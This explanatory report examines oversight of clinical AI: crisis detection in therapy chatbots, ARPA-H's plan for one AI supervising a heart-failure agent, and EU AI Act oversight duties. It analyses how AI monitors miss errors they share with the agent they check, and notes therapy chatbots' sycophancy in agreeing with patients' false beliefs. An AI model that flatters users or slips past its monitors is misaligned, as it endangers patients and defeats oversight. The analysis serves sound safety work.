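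Because Limbic schedules the calls, it can have clinicians on duty when patients are talking, which is much harder with an app that people can open at any hour. But patients' worst moments can come between calls, and this design gives up the constant availability that Therabot's users valued. Yesil Science's *FDA bypasses authorization for generative AI devices* (2026) reports the criticism that companies in the pilot largely define their own safety limits. The announcement doesn't include the number of patients per clinician, which determines how closely anyone can review the sessions.

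### Crisis detection and handover to a person

If nobody reads every message, software has to decide which ones a person should see. Suppose 10,000 patients write as often as Therabot's users did, or about 46,000 messages a day. If 1 in 2,000 messages reveals a real danger, roughly the rate at which Therabot's staff intervened over safety, patients would send 23 such messages a day. A detector that catches 95% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the rest would raise about 480 alerts a day, of which only 22 would be real. Staff would need 40 hours a day to review the alerts at five minutes each, which a service of this size could afford. The detector would still miss about eight dangerous messages a week.

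A low threshold for alerts makes sense if the first response is mild. Asking a patient directly whether she is thinking about suicide does little harm if she isn't. Sending the police to her home can do a great deal of harm, so a person should make that decision.

Published tests suggest that 95% would be a good result for many products. In *Performance of mental health chatbot agents in detecting and managing suicidal ideation*, Pichowicz, Kotas and Piotrowski (2025) sent 29 chatbot apps a series of messages expressing a growing risk of suicide. None met the researchers' standard for an adequate response, and 14 failed a looser standard.

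Large companies have since made progress. OpenAI reported in October 2025 that an updated GPT-5 behaved as intended in 91% of test conversations about suicide and self-harm, compared with 77% for the previous version. OpenAI chose these conversations because they were hard, so failures should be rarer in ordinary use.

In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026), Ramaswamy and colleagues tested OpenAI's consumer health service on invented cases and found a more worrying pattern. The service's crisis message appeared unpredictably, and it appeared more often when the patient had no specific method of suicide in mind than when the patient had one. A developer that tests its crisis detector only on vague statements of despair could miss this problem. These tests covered general-purpose products and consumer apps, so they don't give an error rate for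 Therabot or Unpacked.

Detecting a crisis helps only if the patient then reaches someone. Most chatbots respond to a crisis by displaying a hotline number. MindSite News' *Chatbot Safety* (2026) reports little evidence that this works. In the only study it found of whether users follow through, about a third said they would, and fewer may have called. If a detector catches 95% of crises and a third of those patients contact the hotline, only about 32% of patients in crisis get help that way.

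It would be better for a member of staff to join the conversation or phone the patient. At the FDA meeting, Chase Chick, who runs Gray Sky AI, described an app in which a licensed counsellor steps in when a conversation suggests abuse or a risk of harm. A committee member asked how to stop companies from understaffing such a service if it were required. Chick thought regulators should require enough licensed professionals for the number of users and hold them accountable if they can't keep up. A simpler measure would be to publish how long patients in crisis wait for a person, including at weekends.

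### Other substitutes for live review

**Limits on topics** work well for requests that are easy to recognise. A chatbot can decline to advise on medication, which would have prevented some of the 13 corrections in the Therabot trial. Limiting it to a single condition is much harder because many patients have more than one. The trial's 210 participants had 347 qualifying conditions, about 1.7 each. If a patient using a depression app mentions that she has stopped eating, it isn't enough to tell her that the app doesn't cover this subject.

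**Reviewing a sample** of conversations shows how often the chatbot gives bad replies, but it rarely helps the patients who receive them. With 46,000 replies a day and 1 in 2,000 needing correction, a reviewer who read a random 1% would find one bad reply about every four days and miss around 90 others. Reviewers should read whole conversations, because they could otherwise miss harm that builds up gradually. Testers can also look for failures before patients encounter them. Two speakers from MIT urged the FDA to require companies to give independent researchers access to their models, so that they could simulate patients in crisis.

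**Check-ins with a clinician** can catch problems the chatbot misses. The standard depression questionnaire includes a question about thoughts of death or self-harm, so even patients who would never bring it up are asked. A clinician who sees the score rise for three weeks can change the treatment. But a weekly questionnaire can't catch a crisis that begins the day after the patient fills it out, and someone has to read the answers. Brooke Trainum of the American Psychiatric Association told the committee that clinicians often ignore frequent alerts on patient dashboards, much as security analysts do with theirs.

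Detection, check-ins and limits on topics fail in different ways, so a service is safer with several of them. Detection works between check-ins, and check-ins can reveal a decline that no single message showed. Only limits on topics can stop a harmful reply before the patient reads it, but they fail when the subject is hard to recognise.

### Access and risk

Supporters argue that the realistic alternative to a chatbot is often no treatment. Dartmouth estimates that there are 1,600 Americans with depression or anxiety for every available provider. Nearly 75% of the people who used Therabot were receiving no medication or other therapy at the time. For them, a waiting list is a realistic comparison, although it is a poor test of whether the chatbot's therapy is better than simple attention.

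Supporters also have some evidence on the quality of the therapy. Limbic's *Nature Medicine Study Shows AI Outperforms Therapists on Cognitive Behavioral Therapy* describes a study with 227 participants in which clinicians rated transcripts without knowing whether a person or an AI had conducted the session. About 74% of sessions with Limbic's system scored above the cut-off for the top 10% of human sessions. Limbic ran the study, and a session that follows CBT closely doesn't necessarily make the patient better. The company also reports a recovery rate of 51.7% among users with the most exposure to its system and 32.8% among those with less, but this may be because people who are recovering are more willing to keep using it.

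Critics worry most that chatbots will miss signs a therapist in the room can see, such as weight loss or a patient close to tears, and that they will agree with patients when they shouldn't. Anthony Becker, a military psychiatrist, warned the committee about sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with users at the expense of accuracy. Sycophancy is particularly dangerous in therapy because depression and psychosis both involve false beliefs that feel true. If a patient thinks her family would be better off without her, a sycophantic chatbot may reinforce that belief, while cognitive behavioral therapy (CBT) would help her question it.

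In *Expressing stigma and inappropriate responses prevents LLMs from safely replacing mental health providers*, Moore, Grabb and colleagues (2025) gave language models statements that a therapist should question or explore, including one from a person who believed he was already dead. The models responded appropriately less than 80% of the time, compared with 93% for human therapists. Newer models may do better, and a chatbot trained for therapy should.

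Much of the disagreement arises because each side has different patients in mind. A supervised chatbot is probably better than nothing for an adult with mild depression who faces a year's wait, but the Therabot trial provides no evidence for using one alone with someone who has delusions or recently attempted suicide. Committee members also objected that poorer patients might get chatbots while others got people. But restricting chatbots wouldn't by itself give those patients a therapist, and many already use general-purpose chatbots that nobody designed or tested for treatment.

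### State laws

Several states acted before the FDA's advisers met, as Covington's *FDA to Convene Advisory Committee Meeting on GenAI Mental Health Devices* (2025) notes. Illinois went furthest, with an August 2025 law that allows only licensed professionals to provide therapy. The law bars them from letting AI make therapeutic decisions by itself or communicate therapeutically with clients. AI may draft a treatment plan only if a professional reviews and approves it. Professionals can still use AI for tasks such as scheduling and, with the client's consent, to help with records. Each violation can bring a fine of up to $10,000.

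The Illinois law effectively requires a human in the loop for treatment plans and doesn't allow AI to converse with patients at all. A service like Unpacked would probably be illegal there even though it has clinicians, because the AI speaks to the patient. The law also bars professionals from using AI to detect emotions or mental states. Read literally, this ban could cover software that screens messages for suicidal thoughts, which is one of the more useful things AI could do for a therapist.

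Other states chose different rules. Nevada prohibits companies from claiming that their AI can provide mental healthcare. Utah permits mental health chatbots but requires them to disclose that they are AI, and it restricts the sale of users' data. Since January 2026, California has required companion chatbots, which people use for friendship and emotional support, to have a procedure for responding to suicidal thoughts.

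A ban on AI therapy is easier to enforce than a safety standard, and it protects patients from products that make false claims. But it mostly affects companies that say they offer therapy. Someone in Illinois can still discuss her depression with a general-purpose chatbot every night, without a diagnosis, a treatment plan or a clinician who knows about it.

The state laws may not last. The law firm AGG reviewed all 116 public comments on the FDA meeting in *Paranoid Android* and found that clinician groups wanted uniform federal protections instead of different rules in each state. The White House also wants to replace state rules, but with lighter ones. Its March 2026 framework urged Congress to override much state regulation of AI, according to National Law Review's *Today's Goldilocks Problem* (2026). If Congress did so before the FDA set its own standards, patients could lose the state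 protections and have no rules specific to therapy chatbots in their place.

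## ADVOCATE, a programme to have one AI system supervise another

Reading every message between a therapy chatbot and 100,000 patients would take hundreds of staff. ADVOCATE, a US government programme, aims to have a second AI system do most of this kind of work. It is funding an AI agent, a system that takes actions by itself, to care for people with heart failure between visits. A separate **supervisory agent** will monitor what the first one says and does. The supervisor is meant to move beyond having clinicians approve each output, according to ARPA-H's call for proposals, *Innovative Solutions Opening for Agentic AI-Enabled Cardiovascular Care Transformation (ADVOCATE)* (2026).

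In heart failure, the heart can't pump as much blood as the body needs. The standard treatment combines four classes of drugs, which doctors introduce and increase over months while checking blood pressure, kidney function and other test results. Atman Health (2026), one of the companies in the programme, reports that only about 1% of eligible patients in major registries were on target doses of at least three of the four. That is very low, even allowing for patients who can't tolerate the full doses. Rahul Deo, Atman's chief medical officer, warns that one wrong adjustment can put a patient in the emergency department with high potassium, kidney injury or an abnormal heart rhythm.

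### Budget, teams and timetable

ARPA-H, the agency that runs ADVOCATE, announced the awards on September 9, 2026. It committed up to $33.7 million in the first year of the $62.7 million programme. Atman Health, Tempus AI and UpDoc, the maker of the conversational insulin aid, are each developing a patient-facing agent. Tempus will receive up to $9.5 million and UpDoc up to $9.2 million (Pennic, 2026, *ARPA-H Awards UpDoc Up to $9.2M to Lead ADVOCATE Autonomous Clinical AI*). Stanford University is building the AI system that will supervise the agents. Duke University and the health system Kaiser Permanente will test the agents with patients, and the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory is the outside evaluator.

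The announcement calls the programme four years long, but the plan in the solicitation covers 39 months:

| Months | Planned work |
|---|---|
| 1 to 12 | Build prototypes and test them on simulated patients, after which ARPA-H may drop some teams |
| 13 to 24 | Connect the agents to health records, compare them with cardiologists and apply to the FDA, after which ARPA-H may drop more teams |
| 25 to 39 | Randomly assign patients to the agent or usual care |

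If the schedule began with the September awards, the FDA application would be due around September 2028 and the patient studies would end in late 2029. The teams are still at the first stage. In November 2026, Atman Health was preparing its system for FDA review and appointed an advisory board that includes Robert Califf, a former FDA commissioner.

Haider Warraich, the cardiologist who manages the programme, expects the supervisor to be the harder part, according to Fierce Healthcare's *The Trump administration is creating clinical AI agents*. Yet three teams are working on the patient-facing agent and only one on the supervisor. ARPA-H can drop a weak patient-facing agent and keep the other two, but it has no replacement if Stanford's supervisor disappoints. That could tempt the agency to accept a poor result, which makes the outside evaluator especially important.

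### What the agent may do alone

A doctor will prescribe the agent to a patient, who can then contact it at any hour. It will answer questions, change appointments, advise on diet and exercise, and suggest diagnoses. Most importantly, ARPA-H wants it to write and modify prescriptions. Warraich's benchmark is what a cardiologist could do over the phone.

ARPA-H leaves health systems to decide much of what the agent may do without a clinician's approval, but they must require approval in high-risk situations. The agent's developers must write procedures for passing urgent cases to the right member of staff. Suppose a patient gains two kilograms in three days and his ankles swell, which suggests he is retaining fluid. The agent might increase his dose of a diuretic, a drug that removes fluid, within limits his clinic has set. If he is also breathless while sitting still, the agent should involve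 a member of staff immediately.

The supervisor decides separately whether each output can go ahead or needs a clinician's review. If the agent's reasoning gets worse, the supervisor can stop it and put it into a "safe mode". The agent must still give patients instructions in safe mode, because they still need their drugs. Telling them to continue their current doses is a reasonable default, much like an insulin pump's preset rate, but it would be dangerous for a patient whose last dose change was the mistake.

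The programme needs a good supervisor because its targets for the agent allow many errors. By the end of the second year, the agent's serious error rate must be below 3% and its triage must be appropriate more than 95% of the time. If the error target applies to each treatment decision, an agent could make 29 serious errors in 1,000 decisions and still meet it.

### Three designs for the patient-facing agent

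Neither Atman nor UpDoc lets its language model make the final treatment decision. Atman's model reads medical records and talks to patients, while a deterministic engine chooses the treatment. The engine contains more than 9,000 clinical criteria and 6,900 schedules for adjusting doses, and it records the logic and evidence behind each recommendation. Rahul Patel, Atman's chief executive, argues that a language model shouldn't act alone on reasoning that nobody can examine.

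According to ARPA-H, UpDoc's design uses rules written by clinicians to check every proposed action against approved protocols before the system carries it out. This may give the language model more freedom than Atman's design does. If a protocol allows an increase in either of two drugs, a proposal to increase either one would pass, even if the patient had felt faint the last time a doctor increased one of them.

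Tempus has published less about how its agent will make decisions. The agent will continuously monitor health records and data from home heart-rate monitors, and run a deeper analysis when it detects a meaningful change. This could help a patient who is getting worse but hasn't contacted anyone. It is hard to compare the agent's safety with that of the other two without knowing what limits its choice of treatment.

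A system with fixed rules still needs a supervisor, because the language model can pass the rules wrong facts, as with UpDoc's insulin aid. Many people with heart failure also have kidney disease or diabetes, so the rules have to cover far more combinations than rules for adjusting one type of insulin.

### How Stanford's supervisor could work

ARPA-H describes Stanford's design in one sentence as a pipeline of three stages, each using more computing power than the last. The pipeline filters outliers, screens with rules and then sends cases to an auditing agent, which gives a reason for its verdict on each claim. ARPA-H hasn't published what passes from one stage to the next, so the details in the example below are assumptions.

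Suppose the patient-facing agent tells a 71-year-old woman to double her dose of spironolactone, a heart failure drug that can raise potassium to dangerous levels.

**The outlier filter** compares the reply with the agent's usual behaviour. Doubling the dose of this drug in one step is rare, so the filter sends the reply to the next stage. Ordinary replies go straight to patients. The filter needs little computation because it only calculates how unusual each reply is, but it can't determine whether an unusual reply is wrong.

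**The rules** compare the proposed dose with the patient's recent test results and other drugs. This takes more work because the system has to retrieve and match her records. If her potassium is above the limit for increasing the dose, the rules block the reply. In this case, it is just below the limit but has risen in each of her last three tests. The rules don't cover that rise, so the reply goes to the audit.

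**The auditing agent** splits the reply into claims, such as "your potassium is normal" and "doubling the dose is the recommended next step", and looks for evidence on each in her records and in treatment guidelines. This stage takes the most computation because a language model may have to read hundreds of pages. The agent accepts the claim about the latest potassium result, rejects the one about the dose because of the rising trend, and sends the reply to a clinician with its reasons for both decisions.

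If an audit costs 50 cents, auditing all of a day's 100,000 replies would cost $50,000. If the cheaper stages pass on only 3% of the replies, the audits would cost $1,500.

The saving depends on the early stages passing on the right replies. If the agent wrongly tells dozens of patients a day that swollen ankles are harmless, an outlier filter may not flag the reply because it is so common. Each stage sees only what the previous one passed on, so each of the three has to catch about 97% of the unsafe replies that reach it for the whole pipeline to catch 90%. It would be safer to run the rules on every reply, which takes little compute, and to audit a random sample of the replies that look ordinary.

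Speed is another difficulty. ARPA-H wants the supervisor to respond in less than a second by the end of the second year, but a thorough audit could easily take a minute. A dose change can wait that long, but someone who reports chest pain needs an answer immediately, so the agent should have a fixed emergency instruction that doesn't have to wait for an audit.

The auditing agent's reasons would help a clinician see what to check, but they may not be what produced its verdict. *Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents* (2026) suggests removing results from a patient's chart to see which findings an agent relies on. If the auditing agent gives the same verdict on the spironolactone dose without the potassium results, the verdict probably didn't depend on them.

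### The work that returns to clinicians

Suppose the patient-facing agent sends 100,000 replies a day, of which 100 are unsafe. A supervisor that catches 90% of the unsafe replies stops 90 and misses 10. If it also flags 1% of the 99,900 safe replies, it adds 999 false alarms. Clinicians then receive 1,089 flags a day, which take about 36 hours to review at two minutes each.

This is far less work than having clinicians read everything, which would take more than 3,300 hours. But it still requires about five clinicians working seven productive hours each day, and only one flag in 12 is a real problem, the same base-rate difficulty that wears down security analysts. If tired clinicians wrongly approve 20% of the 90 unsafe replies, another 18 reach patients, nearly twice as many as the supervisor missed.

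The workload also grows with the number of patients. At two replies per patient per day, 100,000 replies a day would serve 50,000 people. Atman puts the number of Americans with heart failure at 7.7 million. If the programme served all of them, about 800 clinicians would be needed each day to review flags, and about 1,500 unsafe replies a day would get past the supervising AI.

Meeting ARPA-H's targets wouldn't show that a supervisor is good enough. One target is a score above 95% for the supervisor's "ability to ascertain accuracy" of the clinical agent. If that means the share of replies it judges correctly, a supervisor that approved every reply in this example would score 99.9%. The evaluator should separately report the share of unsafe replies the supervisor catches and the share of safe replies it flags.

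### When both systems make the same mistake

The supervisor may be worse at catching this agent's errors than at catching errors in general. Suppose 30 of the 100 unsafe replies come from a mistake both systems learned, such as an outdated dose limit that appears in many medical texts. The supervisor would then pass all 30. If it catches 90% of the other 70, it misses 7 more, for a total of 37 instead of 10.

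In general, let *s* be the share of unsafe replies that come from shared errors, and *m* the share of the others that the supervisor misses. If it misses every shared error, the total share it misses is

*s* + (1 − *s*)*m*

In the example, even a supervisor that caught all the other errors would miss 30 replies. Making its errors different from the agent's therefore helps more than improving it in general.

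A test with planted errors could easily hide the problem, because the researchers who write the unsafe replies may choose mistakes that the supervisor recognises. They might then measure a catch rate of 90% when the true rate is 63%. To find the true rate, clinicians have to examine the agent's own replies without seeing the supervisor's verdicts, and include a random sample of the replies it passed.

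In its solicitation, ARPA-H calls independent development and training of the supervisor essential, partly to keep it from simply agreeing with the agent. According to ARPA-H's *ADVOCATE Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)*, an organisation that wanted to build both systems had to submit separate, technically independent proposals.

Separate teams can still produce similar systems. ARPA-H ruled out building new foundation models, so every team has to start from an existing one. Only a few companies supply the best models. OpenAI and Microsoft are supporting UpDoc's work, and if Stanford also chose an OpenAI model, the agent and its supervisor could share most of their original training. The same health systems will supply patient records to both teams, and their clinicians will give feedback to both systems.

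Independence would therefore require different foundation models, different training data as far as possible, and different evidence about the patient. If a bathroom scale reads three kilograms too low, both systems may conclude that a patient isn't retaining fluid, however different their models are. The supervisor could catch the error by asking about swelling or comparing the reading with the weight from a recent clinic visit.

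A rule-based supervisor offers another kind of independence. *ClinGuard* (2026) describes a supervisory layer that applies deterministic rules and gives no clinical advice itself. Such a layer can't invent facts as a language model can, but the people who write its rules could rely on the same outdated guideline as the model.

### Evidence on machine checks

Good measurements of AI supervisors in patient care are scarce. ClinGuard's developers built it on stored hospital records and don't claim that it improves safety or reduces workload. The most encouraging clinical result comes from the trial of traffic-light ratings for ChatGPT's advice, but a doctor made every decision in that trial, so it doesn't show how well the ratings would work alone.

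Researchers are starting to compare different kinds of check directly. *Safeguarding Agentic AI in Radiology Workflows* (2026) tests an agent that proposes entries and other actions in a radiology system. One version has only basic permission checks. Another adds 11 deterministic rules, which confirm, for example, that a cited document exists, belongs to the right patient and is the current version. The agent gets a short reason for each rejection and at most two chances to correct the action. The study also tests verification by a language model with access to the proposed action and all the sources available to the agent. This comparison is useful because a rule can easily confirm that a report belongs to the patient, but judging whether the report supports what the agent wrote requires some understanding of the text.

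An option that needs fewer resources is to use the agent's own confidence to decide which work people review. *READY or Not* (2026) applies this to agents that audit patient records. After each audit, the agent states its confidence, and the system either accepts the result or sends it to a person, depending on a threshold. Since the threshold doesn't affect the audit, researchers can compare many thresholds on the same results. But no threshold will help if the agent states the same confidence every time, as the small models in the security simulation did.

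### Physicians who review the work later

A different approach still requires a physician's approval, but not immediately. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025) tested this with a version of AMIE, Google's system for medical conversations. The AI interviews the patient but may not give individual medical advice. It prepares a summary and a proposed diagnosis and plan, which a primary care physician later reviews before deciding what to tell the patient.

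In a randomised study of simulated text consultations, the researchers compared the AI with nurse practitioners, physician assistants and primary care physicians who worked under the same restriction. The AI followed the restriction accurately, and the supervising physicians strongly preferred its consultations. But the human clinicians were not used to working this way, so the comparison may have been unfair to them. The study also can't show how carefully a busy physician would review the fiftieth case of the day, especially when the AI wrote the summary.

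Delayed review suits much of heart failure care because doctors adjust the drugs over weeks. In the example with 50,000 patients, suppose 10,000 each have a dose changed every two weeks, or about 714 changes a day. Approving them all at two minutes each would take about 24 hours of work, less than the 36 hours needed to review the supervisor's flags. Two minutes may be too short for a careful decision, and approving doses would not catch bad advice in ordinary conversation. Still, a health system could reasonably start by having a physician approve all dose changes and using the supervisor for everything else.

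ARPA-H, by contrast, has pushed teams toward automation. Apadula notes in *ARPA-H's ADVOCATE Program* that an amendment to the solicitation made a high degree of automation a primary consideration in judging proposals.

### Too few cardiologists, and who answers for mistakes

Supporters' main argument is that there aren't enough cardiologists. Atman cites a 2024 analysis which found that 1,454 of the 3,143 US counties, about 46%, have none. This figure overstates the shortage somewhat, since those counties tend to have fewer people and some patients can travel to the next one. But in TechTarget's *Inside HHS's AI push*, Warraich says that even patients who can see a cardiologist often don't get the quality of care he would want for his own. The very low share of patients on target doses also suggests that occasional appointments aren't working well, and an agent that checks in every few days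 could plausibly help.

The shortage also limits what escalation can achieve. When the agent passes a difficult case to a person, that person may be a family doctor with no cardiologist nearby. A health system that adopts the agent because it lacks specialists therefore has to arrange specialist cover for the cases the agent can't handle, perhaps by telephone.

John Whyte, chief executive of the American Medical Association (AMA), told reporters that autonomous heart care without clear physician oversight "raises serious concerns about patient safety". Jewett reports in *US health officials move quickly to deploy medical AI despite concerns* that some health officials think federal medical AI projects are moving too fast on inadequate evidence, and that Silicon Valley investors have too much influence. Jewett singles out Vinod Khosla, whose firm backs Atman.

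In October 2026, the AMA published a non-binding framework that allows clinical agents to have authority only if evidence supports it and only for as long as they perform well. According to Kallur, in *American Medical Association Releases AI Governance Framework*, accountability should depend on each party's authority, control, knowledge of the risks and ability to prevent harm.

By those criteria, the doctor who prescribed the agent should bear little blame for a bad reply she never saw. The health system set the limits on what the agent could do alone, the agent's developer produced the reply, and the supervisor's developer built the check that passed it. Each could blame the others. ARPA-H requires the health systems to name accountable teams, but that doesn't determine who compensates an injured patient. The parties should agree on who does before the first patient enrols, just as the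 makers of connected insulin pumps must agree on who investigates injuries.

The planned studies also might not show how much the supervisor contributes. Patients with the agent could do better than those with usual care whether the supervisor prevented many injuries or was rarely needed. The DCRI, Duke's clinical research institute, plans to evaluate the supervisor as well as the agents.

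## The EU AI Act's duty of human oversight

Article 14 of the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), or AI Act, will require that people be able to oversee systems the Act classes as high-risk. A European hospital that adopted an agent like ADVOCATE's therefore couldn't leave its supervision entirely to a second AI system once the duty applies. In July 2026, lawmakers postponed the duty to December 2027 for a list of sensitive uses and to August 2028 for medical devices.

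### Which systems are high-risk

An AI system can be high-risk because it is used for a purpose listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring, credit checks or remote biometric identification. Remote biometric identification software identifies people without their active involvement, usually by comparing their faces with a database. The term excludes software that matches a traveller to her own passport.

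A system can also be high-risk because it is part of a product that EU safety law already covers. *MDCG 2025-6* (2025), guidance from the Medical Device Coordination Group, a body of national representatives, explains that an AI medical device is high-risk if an independent assessor has to examine it before sale. That covers every device in class IIa or above, but few in class I, the lowest risk class, and none that a hospital makes for its own use under the exemption in the device rules.

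Much security work falls outside the duty. Annex III lists safety components of critical infrastructure as high-risk, but the Act's preamble excludes components that serve only cybersecurity, so a tool that sorts alerts in a security operations centre usually won't be high-risk. Software that detects guns on camera probably isn't high-risk either, because it identifies objects and not people. Some medical devices may also fall outside the duty. The Act defines AI as a system that infers from its input how to produce an output, and an insulin pump that only applies thresholds written by engineers may not meet that definition.

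### What the maker must build in

The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the duty's wording as of 27 July 2026, which the July amendments left unchanged. Makers must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Oversight should prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from reasonably foreseeable misuse. The maker can build the necessary measures into the system, specify measures for the organisation that uses it, or both. These measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context.

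The maker must also enable the overseer to do five things, as far as is appropriate and proportionate. Suppose a hospital uses software that flags possible bleeding on brain scans, so that a radiologist reads those scans first:

| What the overseer must be able to do | What this could mean for the scan software |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's abilities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies | The manual gives the miss rate for small bleeds, and a chart shows sudden changes in the share of scans flagged |
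| Remain aware of automation bias | Training includes scans that the software got wrong |
| Interpret the output correctly | The screen warns that an unflagged scan may still show a bleed |
| Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | The radiologist can move any patient up the list |
| Intervene, or stop the system so that it halts in a safe state | One command restores the list to order of arrival |

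The second requirement is the weakest, because a maker has to help overseers remain aware of automation bias but does not have to show that they resist it. The doctors in the Pakistani trial did worse when the advice was wrong, despite their training. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, argue that requiring makers to promote awareness does too little about the design choices and working conditions that cause the bias. They want the Act's technical standards to draw on research about how people work with AI.

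### What the organisation using it must provide

Under Article 26 of the Act, an organisation that uses a high-risk AI system, called a deployer, must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the support they need. It must also follow the maker's instructions, monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months and suspend use if the system appears to present a risk. The July amendments softened a general duty to teach staff about AI, but according to Mondaq's *The Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force Today* (2026), the stricter training duty for high-risk systems remains.

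These rules cover two of the four conditions for a real check, the reviewer's skill and authority. They don't set a minimum time per case or a maximum caseload. A hospital could assign 600 scans a day to one well-trained radiologist with full authority to overrule the software, which would leave her 48 seconds per scan in an eight-hour shift. A regulator could argue that this oversight isn't effective or that the radiologist lacks support, but couldn't cite a numerical limit in the Act.

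Neither article requires anyone to measure how many of the system's errors the overseer catches. The Medical Device Coordination Group does expect makers to validate human oversight, along with accuracy and cybersecurity, but it doesn't specify a test. An obvious one would be to plant known errors among real cases.

### Two people for some biometric matches

Article 14 adds a stricter rule for remote biometric identification. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. If a casino's cameras matched a visitor to its list of banned players, two such people would have to confirm the match before the casino could remove him. The maker has to support this, for instance by keeping the match locked until two staff members have recorded their decisions.

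The rule has a large exception for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, where it does not apply if EU or national law considers it disproportionate. There are practical reasons for this, since a small border post may have only one officer on duty at night. But the exception covers the uses in which a false match can lead to jail or deportation, and its wording doesn't limit it to emergencies. Whether police need a second reviewer may therefore depend on the country.

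Even where the rule applies, it might not prevent an arrest like Angela Lipps's, since a close look-alike can fool both reviewers. The word "separately" also doesn't clearly require anyone to hide the first reviewer's answer from the second.

A provision in Article 26 fits her case better. It bars police who search recorded images from making a decision with adverse legal effects on someone based solely on the system's output. The rule resembles the West Fargo policy against relying on a match alone, and has no exception for disproportionate burden. The word "solely" weakens it, because a detective could claim that he looked at the photo himself and agreed with the software. A court would then have to decide whether his glance counts as separate evidence.

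### A device that nobody can watch

An insulin pump whose dosing algorithm was trained on patient data would be high-risk under the AI Act, because EU device law puts closed-loop devices in class III, the highest class. Like the pumps already on sale, it would adjust doses without anyone approving or watching each decision.

Article 14 does not require a person to approve each output. It does require oversight measures that suit the system's autonomy, which could mean either that a more autonomous device needs closer live supervision or that the maker may use other safeguards where live supervision makes no sense.

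The Medical Device Coordination Group leans towards the second reading. It treats human oversight as a way to control risk, and applies the order of priority from device law: safe design first, then protective measures such as alarms, then safety information. It also wants built-in limits that the system can't override. For a highly autonomous surgical device, it advises makers not to allow human intervention during critical parts of an operation if intervening would leave the patient at risk. The guidance isn't binding, and no court has tested it because the relevant duties don't yet apply.

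Limits set in advance protect the patient best, because a cap on the dose works whether or not anyone is awake. But if a cap alone counted as human oversight, a manufacturer could meet the duty without involving any human. The argument for counting a cap as oversight is stronger if a clinician chooses it for each patient and can change it.

A stop function has to bring the device to a safe state. For the pump, this means turning off the learned algorithm and returning to a preset rate. The patient has to be conscious to use the stop function.

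Alarms can bring a person back into the loop, but only if they sound early enough. An alarm 20 minutes before glucose falls dangerously low gives the patient time to eat something, but one that sounds as the patient loses consciousness helps only if somebody else hears it.

A clinician can review two weeks of records and then correct the settings. This is oversight during the period of use, but it can't reverse a dose already given, so review alone would probably not be enough.

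Together, the four measures could plausibly satisfy Article 14 for the pump. The article would be harder to satisfy for a therapy chatbot, because a chatbot has no equivalent of a dose cap or a preset rate. If the chatbot treats serious depression, effective oversight may require staff who can join the conversation.

The Act also leaves a gap when patients use a device at home. Its definition of a deployer excludes anyone who uses AI for a personal, non-professional purpose. A clinic that prescribes the pump and monitors the results might count as the deployer, but if a patient buys a therapy app herself, there may be no deployer. In that case, nobody has to assign a trained overseer or suspend the app when it goes wrong, and the patient depends on the safeguards the maker built in.

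### Responsibility without control

Critics object that a duty of oversight can make people responsible for harm they had no real chance to prevent. In 2022, Ben Green surveyed 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms and concluded that people generally can't do what such policies expect. He also argued that the policies make faulty systems look acceptable. He would require agencies to show evidence that the proposed oversight works before they adopt an algorithm.

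Madeleine Elish (2019) named the effect on the individual a "moral crumple zone". The front of a car crumples to protect the people inside, and the nearest human likewise absorbs the blame when an automated system he barely controlled fails. The radiologist with 48 seconds per scan is in this position. If she overlooks a bleed that the software missed, the hospital can show that she had the training and authority to catch it.

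A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, goes further, arguing there is no evidence that oversight works. That is too strong, since the untrained reviewers in the October 2026 face-matching test caught most of the false matches. But evidence from one task and one group of reviewers can't justify oversight in general.

Defenders of the Act can reply that it places its duties on makers and deployers, not on the employee who does the checking. Companies that breach these duties face fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (or whichever is lower for smaller companies). The oversight duty also forces makers to design for intervention before they sell a product. A company that must explain how a patient can safely stop its pump at 3 a.m. has to build a fallback, which an independent assessor can examine.

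This reply is convincing for features that an assessor can inspect. Anyone can check within minutes that a stop button works, but it takes an experiment to find out whether a rushed radiologist notices what the software missed. Makers may therefore concentrate on the features that are easy to check. The Act also doesn't stop a hospital from disciplining the radiologist, or a national court from finding her negligent.

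Liability law will help some injured patients. New EU rules cover software and apply to products that go on sale after 9 December 2026. If a defective product injures someone, the maker can't reduce the compensation by pointing to a third party's mistake, such as a radiologist's. But the compensation can be reduced if the injured person was also at fault. A patient who oversees his own device at home could therefore receive less because he slept through an alarm.

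### When the duty applies, and to which devices

The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the AI Act, took effect on 27 July 2026. Its preamble attributes the delay to late technical standards and slow preparation by national authorities. The high-risk duties, including Articles 14 and 26, now follow this timetable:

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for the Commission to specify where product law can replace parts of the AI Act |
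| 2 December 2027 | Duties begin for the uses in Annex III, 16 months later than planned |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties begin for medical devices and other regulated products, a year later than planned |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) points out that these dates are fixed and no longer depend on whether the standards are ready. However, most systems already on the market are exempt until their design changes significantly. The exemption covers a whole model, so if a company lawfully sells one unit of a device in July 2028, it can keep selling identical units for years without meeting Article 14. This gives companies a reason to rush devices onto the market before the deadline and put off major improvements afterwards.

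The content of the duty could also change for medical devices. The amendments allow the Commission to limit certain requirements, including Article 14, where device law protects people at least as well. The Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, then have three months to object and can extend this to six. If the Commission took all the time it is allowed, makers might not know the result until February 2028, six months before they had to comply.

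A separate proposal, the European Commission's *Proposal for a regulation to simplify rules* (2025), would move medical devices to the part of Annex I where most of the AI Act, including Articles 14 and 26, doesn't apply directly. According to Gleiss Lutz's *Healthcare and Life Sciences*, the Commission would have to take the Act's requirements into account when it wrote later rules for devices. In May 2026, negotiators on the Omnibus agreed to leave devices where they were, but this proposal is still before the Parliament and the Council.

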